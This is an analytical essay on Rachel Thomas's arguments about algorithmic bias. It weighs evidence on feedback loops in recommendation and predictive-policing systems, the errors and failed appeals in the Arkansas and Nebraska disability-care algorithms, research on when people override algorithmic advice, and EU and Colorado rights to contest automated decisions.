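Thomas's surgeon example shows how bias might begin to grow. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a program on online biographies to guess people's occupations. In the version of the example in Thomas's textbook chapter, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the program correctly identified.

These figures imply that the program was about 23% less likely to recognise a female surgeon than a male one. Thomas explained in her lecture that the program had learned to guess another occupation when a woman's biography left some doubt, because most surgeons in the data were men and that guess was more often right.

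This is amplification, but the gap does not widen as the program reads more biographies. It would widen if a recruiter used the program to find surgeons and then trained the next version only on the people it had found. If each version missed women at the same rate, their share would fall from 14.6% to 11.6%, then to about 9.2% and 7.2%. De-Arteaga's experiment did not include such a feedback loop.

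### When a feedback loop runs away

Thomas used YouTube to illustrate feedback loops. Its recommendation program suggested conspiracy videos because people watched them. The people who liked these videos also watched a lot of YouTube, so their viewing counted heavily in the data, and the program recommended more of them. Her chapter also describes a loop that didn't involve viewers, which she learned about from Aurélien Géron, a former head of YouTube's video classification team. The program used a channel's topic to classify its videos, and used the videos to work out the channel's topic. A cooking video that named the camera might be classified as photography, which made the whole channel look like a photography channel. Engineers could break this loop by classifying the videos a second time without the channel's topic, and using only those results to label the channel.

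Thomas uses Meetup as an example of a feedback loop that engineers prevented. Meetup is a website where people find local groups, and men showed more interest than women in its technology events. A program that learned this would recommend fewer such events to women, fewer women would attend, and the next round of data would make women look even less interested. Evan Estola, the company's lead machine learning engineer, and his team left gender out of that part of the model.

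In the published textbook, Thomas and her co-authors wrote that feedback loops can make small amounts of bias grow exponentially. Some loops do this, but only under particular conditions. Danielle Ensign and colleagues worked out those conditions for policing in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018).

Ensign and colleagues model police patrols with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood, and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. They see no crime in the neighbourhood they didn't visit. Ensign and colleagues proved that if one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, this process eventually sends the police there almost every day.

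If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, an existing imbalance tends to persist instead of growing. Suppose past prejudice leads the police to send 60% of patrols to one area and 40% to the other. They find about 60% of the crime in the first area, which appears to confirm the split. Nobody would discover the bias from the data, but it would not get worse on average. It would get worse immediately if the department sent every patrol to whichever area ranked highest.

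How fast the gap in patrols grows depends on whether the police keep old data. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 9% of visits to the other, and the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour. If the police keep all the old balls, the first area's share of patrols rises from 50% to only about 61% after some 16,000 recorded crimes. If they instead empty the urn each round and refill it in proportion to the latest finds, the ratio of the first area's patrols to the second's grows by a ninth every round, and the first area gets 89% of patrols after 20 rounds. Only this second process is exponential, and it stops being exponential once one area has nearly all the patrols.

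Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they come from both areas regardless of where the police go, but in Ensign's model they do not remove it. Giving less weight to each crime found in an area that the police visit often does remove it, and lets the system learn the true crime rates. The loop therefore results from design choices that an agency can check before it buys the software.

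### What experiments on loops have found

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested a feedback loop between people and AI in *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*. Participants looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. A program trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time. New participants who saw the program's answers became more likely to choose "sad" themselves.

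The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and leaning towards "sad" was an easy way to match them. It did not do this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, and people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate. The biased program increased people's bias more than seeing other people's answers did, partly because it was more biased and partly because participants gave its answers more weight. This favours Thomas, since it compares the program's influence with that of other people. But the experiment followed the bias from people to a program and back only once, so it did not test whether the bias would keep growing if the cycle were repeated.

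Experiments on YouTube have found much weaker loops than Thomas's example suggests. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) built automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then kept copying the user, while others switched to following YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users chose. The difference was greatest for users who watched the most partisan content.

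Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether video recommendations change political opinions. They built a video site with real YouTube videos and assigned nearly 9,000 people to balanced or slanted recommendations. The recommendations changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Neither experiment shows that Thomas was wrong about YouTube in 2018, because both teams studied the site after January 2019, when the company announced changes to recommend fewer conspiracy videos. Liu's participants also watched for only a short time, and a feedback loop might take months to have an effect. Still, the best available evidence does not support treating YouTube as a typical case of bias that grows out of control.

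### Human institutions do this too

An obvious objection is that people standardised decisions and created feedback loops long before computers. Thousands of clerks following a government manual apply the same rule, right or wrong. A bank that refuses to lend in a neighbourhood never learns which residents would have repaid. A police chief who sends officers wherever they made the most arrests last month would produce the loop in Ensign's urn model without any software.

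In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, officers received patrol locations from a predictive program on some days and from human crime analysts on others. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded the company that sold the program. A trial of this length could also miss a feedback loop that develops slowly. The similar results could also mean that the analysts and the program shared a bias, because both relied on police records. The trial still counts against assuming that a program will make policing more biased than it was under the people it replaces.

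The objection is weaker against the argument about uniformity. A manual standardises a rule, but the clerks who apply it still read files differently, and some will notice when a result makes no sense. Under Australia's old system, an officer who saw a mismatch would ring the employer before deciding that anyone owed money. The department had used computers to find mismatches for years, and it could have continued to do so while keeping that check.

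## Appeals and overrides: can a wrong decision be corrected?

An official can override the software to stop a wrong decision, or the person affected can appeal afterwards. Thomas thinks both often fail. Her most frequent example is a home-care programme in Arkansas.

### How Arkansas divided up home care

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for aides who help elderly and disabled Arkansans with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2013, a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help to give, according to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people facing cuts. The state then introduced an assessment with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. From January 2016, nurses only asked the questions, and an algorithm set the hours.

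The nurse scored many abilities from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The software worked through about 60 of the answers like a flowchart until it reached one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours of care. Colin Lecher reported in his Verge investigation, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), that a one-point difference on one question could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month.

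The algorithm came from interRAI, a nonprofit network of health researchers. It set how much care one group should get relative to another, but the state chose the actual hours, and later admitted in court that it had lost the data behind them. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, acknowledged that it doesn't calculate how much care people need. A tight budget could therefore have produced large cuts even if the software had worked perfectly.

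Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. She needed an aide to get out of bed, wash and eat, and for years she received the maximum of 56 hours of help a week. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a computer and told her she would get 32. Her condition had not improved, and the assessor could not explain the cut.

Thomas wrote in 2018 that Dobbs lost 20 hours a week, which seems to be a slight understatement. Lecher's figures show a loss of 24 hours, or 43%. Dobbs is not among the seven plaintiffs in the Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), so court records don't settle which figure is right. But Andy Davis, in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, reports the same 24-hour cut, from 56 hours to 32, for Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy.

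A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials replied that many others had gained hours and that the nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism. They didn't publish how large the gains and losses were, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the hours had gone to people who needed them more.

### How the errors came out

Legal Aid sued in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose hours the state wanted to cut from 46 to 35. At the trial that October, their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group by hand. His result differed from the software's. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that it had been using the wrong calculation.

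The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The supplier accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its mistake. Fries estimated that leaving out diabetes had hurt about 19% of recipients, but he did not call it an error, since New York used the same version.

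Nobody took responsibility for the system. Nurses told people that the computer had made the decision. The programme's director and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could. The company's president said that, as far as he knew, it had been using the right version. Lecher asked Fries whether somebody should explain the system to the people it affected. Fries replied, "It's probably something we should do", and added that he should probably also dust under his bed. He later said that explaining it was the job of whoever implemented the system.

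Thomas quotes the remark about dusting as an example of callousness. She leaves out that Fries had recommended phasing in any cuts and letting staff adjust the results, and that by his account Arkansas ignored him. If so, the state could have used the same algorithm with a human check and chose not to.

### An explanation is not recourse

Recipients in Arkansas had 30 days to appeal, although Thomas said in her 2020 lecture that the state had no appeals process. Those who appealed within ten days were supposed to keep their hours of care until the hearing, but they could owe the state for that care if they lost. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016.

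He was an exception. By one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of those nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural arguments. At a hearing, a woman could show that the nurse had written down a wrong answer, but she had little chance of showing that the software had put correct answers into the wrong group, because the department itself couldn't check that.

Thomas later used a better standard, that an appeal should be "meaningful" and "timely". She took the wording from the Santa Clara Principles, guidelines for social media companies that remove users' posts. An appeal that gets an automatic reply, or an answer months later, would not meet this standard.

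Thomas also distinguished an explanation from recourse, a working way to get a wrong decision changed. She gave the example of a person refused a loan, who asks why but mainly wants to know what they could do to get one. An explanation of what to do differently would not have helped Dobbs, who could do nothing about having cerebral palsy and needed somebody with the power to change the decision.

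The court gave Jacobs an explanation. According to Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the judge rejected her claim that the state lacked clear enough standards, but agreed that its notices were inadequate. The state rewrote its notices and resumed using the algorithm. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, lost them again under the new notices, and recovered them during her appeal.

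Thomas cites an algorithm in France that made errors in at least 60,000 benefits cases, an example she took from Human Rights Watch's 2021 report *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*. One woman's case manager agreed that a bug had stopped her payments and that she was entitled to them, but had no power to restart them.

Washington, D.C., dismissed Sarah Wysocki, the teacher in Cathy O'Neil's book, in 2011, largely because a formula gave her a low score for her pupils' progress. She suspected that somebody at the pupils' previous school had inflated their earlier test results, which would make honest results in her class look like a decline. Officials decided the evidence was inconclusive and let the dismissal stand.

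In Thomas's older Colorado case, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system in the mid-2000s, and the system denied Medicaid to some pregnant women. The legal organisation NCLEJ reports that in 2004, the year the system launched, the plaintiffs won an injunction requiring an emergency process for people who had lost benefits. The system still has problems. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) cites a 2023 audit of people denied benefits for failing to provide information, which found that more than 85% had never been told what was needed.

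Thomas said appeals processes are missing because people mistakenly believe that software is always accurate and because agencies that buy it to save money don't want to pay for appeals. An agency that wants to cut benefits also has a reason to make appeals difficult, since each successful appeal reduces the saving. She wanted designers to build contestability, meaning ways to question a result, into a system from the start instead of adding it after something goes wrong.

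### What changed afterwards

Ledgerwood and six others sued again, this time in state court. In May 2018 a judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly announced the change, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment because the federal Medicaid agency refused to approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports.

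After Arkansas introduced a different assessment in January 2019, problems arose in the appeals themselves. Three people asked to keep their care while they appealed, as the law allowed, but the state cut it anyway. They went without it for two to three months, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). The state called this a mistake. Under a settlement described in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023), care now continues automatically during a timely appeal unless the person opts out.

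Nebraska adopted another interRAI assessment in July 2025, for people with developmental disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that about a quarter of the roughly 3,400 people already receiving services moved to a higher level of funding, while nearly 600 moved to a lower one. By the end of January 2026, the state had closed 107 appeals without reversing any decisions. It upheld its decision in 61 cases, and the other 46 were dismissed or withdrawn, some after staff adjusted the assessment. Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* (2026) reports that none of 230 appeals had succeeded by May.

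Curt Safranek listed 49 problems in the assessment of his son Will, who had missed the higher level by 0.01 points. The state changed several answers, but the score stayed the same, and the state refused to send a different assessor. Another father, Lehn Straub, noticed that the assessor had marked behavioural symptoms such as wandering and verbal abuse as "not present" for his son, who cannot walk or speak.

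Nebraska's lawmakers responded in April 2026 by requiring a supervisor to review any assessment that lowers a person's level. A lawsuit filed in May alleges that the state relied on secret criteria and never explained a 35% cut, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. A contractor was still reviewing the tool in August, as Josh Reyes reported in *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives* (2026).

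### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

A defender of algorithms can reply that these are failures of government. Agencies choose whether to offer a proper appeal, and they denied people fair hearings long before they had computers. In *Elder*, the plaintiffs blamed computers for cutting care automatically, but they also blamed staff for not checking appeals.

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the New York bail simulation, went further in a 2019 New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which compared two of his own studies. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand sent employers nearly 5,000 invented résumés and found that white-sounding names drew about 50% more replies than Black-sounding ones. The study was slow, and it gave employers no obvious way to change how their managers thought.

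The second study, led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by how much it predicted they would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it ranked Black patients too low. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

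Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein made the legal case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that an algorithm's decisions can be easier to investigate for discrimination than a person's. A manager accused of discrimination can give an innocent reason and may even believe it. Investigators can't rerun her decision with one fact about the applicant changed, but they can rerun a program's. They can also examine its training data and what its designers told it to predict. Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that this advantage depends on rules requiring organisations to keep such records and let investigators see them.

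The Arkansas case partly supports the view that algorithms are easier to correct than people. Fries exposed the error by working through a single case, and one correction to the code could have helped hundreds of people. Correcting the private judgement of every nurse in the state would have been much harder. But as Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out, winning an appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

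But it took a federal trial to get Fries to do the calculation. The judge later ordered the state to pay for 378.9 hours of legal work, half of what Legal Aid had asked for. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Lecher reports that in December 2017, more than a year after the trial, an official said he believed the state was still not counting diabetes.

Access was even harder to get in Idaho, which cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42% around 2011 and refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and it came out in court that the state had discarded most of its data as too flawed to use and built the formula on the rest. Obermeyer's team, by contrast, had both the software's scores and the patients' health records. Algorithms are easier to audit than people when investigators have that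 kind of access, and easier to fix when someone can make the owner act on the findings.

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* objects to the comparison for a different reason, which is that software often replaces a bureaucracy rather than one person's judgement. Bureaucracies give reasons and hear appeals because individual officials are biased and hard to understand, so people being "black boxes" too doesn't justify removing those protections. Software also limits what people can say in their own defence. In Arkansas, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee. A human reader would have seen that this was absurd, but the form had no place to point it out.

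### Do people override the computer?

Arkansas did not let its nurses override the algorithm. Thomas also worried that people who can override an algorithm will defer to it anyway, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Judges often override algorithmic recommendations. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which in the early 2000s began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state hoped to avoid incarcerating the least risky quarter of those bound for jail or prison. Comparing sentences before and after the change, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges also departed from the recommendations systematically. For example, they were lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated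 as risky largely because of their age. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Overriding an algorithm can make a decision worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm didn't have, and to have reacted less to striking events.

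Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did better. For a time, a technical fault made their screening tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could read the report of abuse and see that the score didn't match it.

The strongest support for Thomas comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, using résumés that were matched for quality but signalled race through names and memberships. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The advice influenced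 even some participants who thought it was poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand made people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

The difference probably comes from what people know and what they have at stake. Judges have firm views about sentencing and answer for their decisions, and Allegheny's workers had details that the tool did not use. Wilson's participants were choosing among equally qualified strangers in an online experiment, so they had nothing to lose by following the advice. A recruiter with hundreds of similar résumés and little time is more like them than like a judge. Thomas's claim is too broad for courts, but it may well be right for the quick, high-volume screening that employers most want to automate.

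### Legal rights in December 2026

European data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018. If a decision is allowed under a contract or with the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

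The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. It also requires that the people overseeing the system can override it and are made aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not explicitly include the right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before then.

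Colorado's 2024 AI law included a right to appeal to a human where technically feasible. Lawmakers delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, people who receive an unfavourable decision will be able to ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request human review. The organisation has to provide that review only as far as is commercially reasonable, so it can still refuse because of cost, which Thomas gave as one reason appeals are missing.
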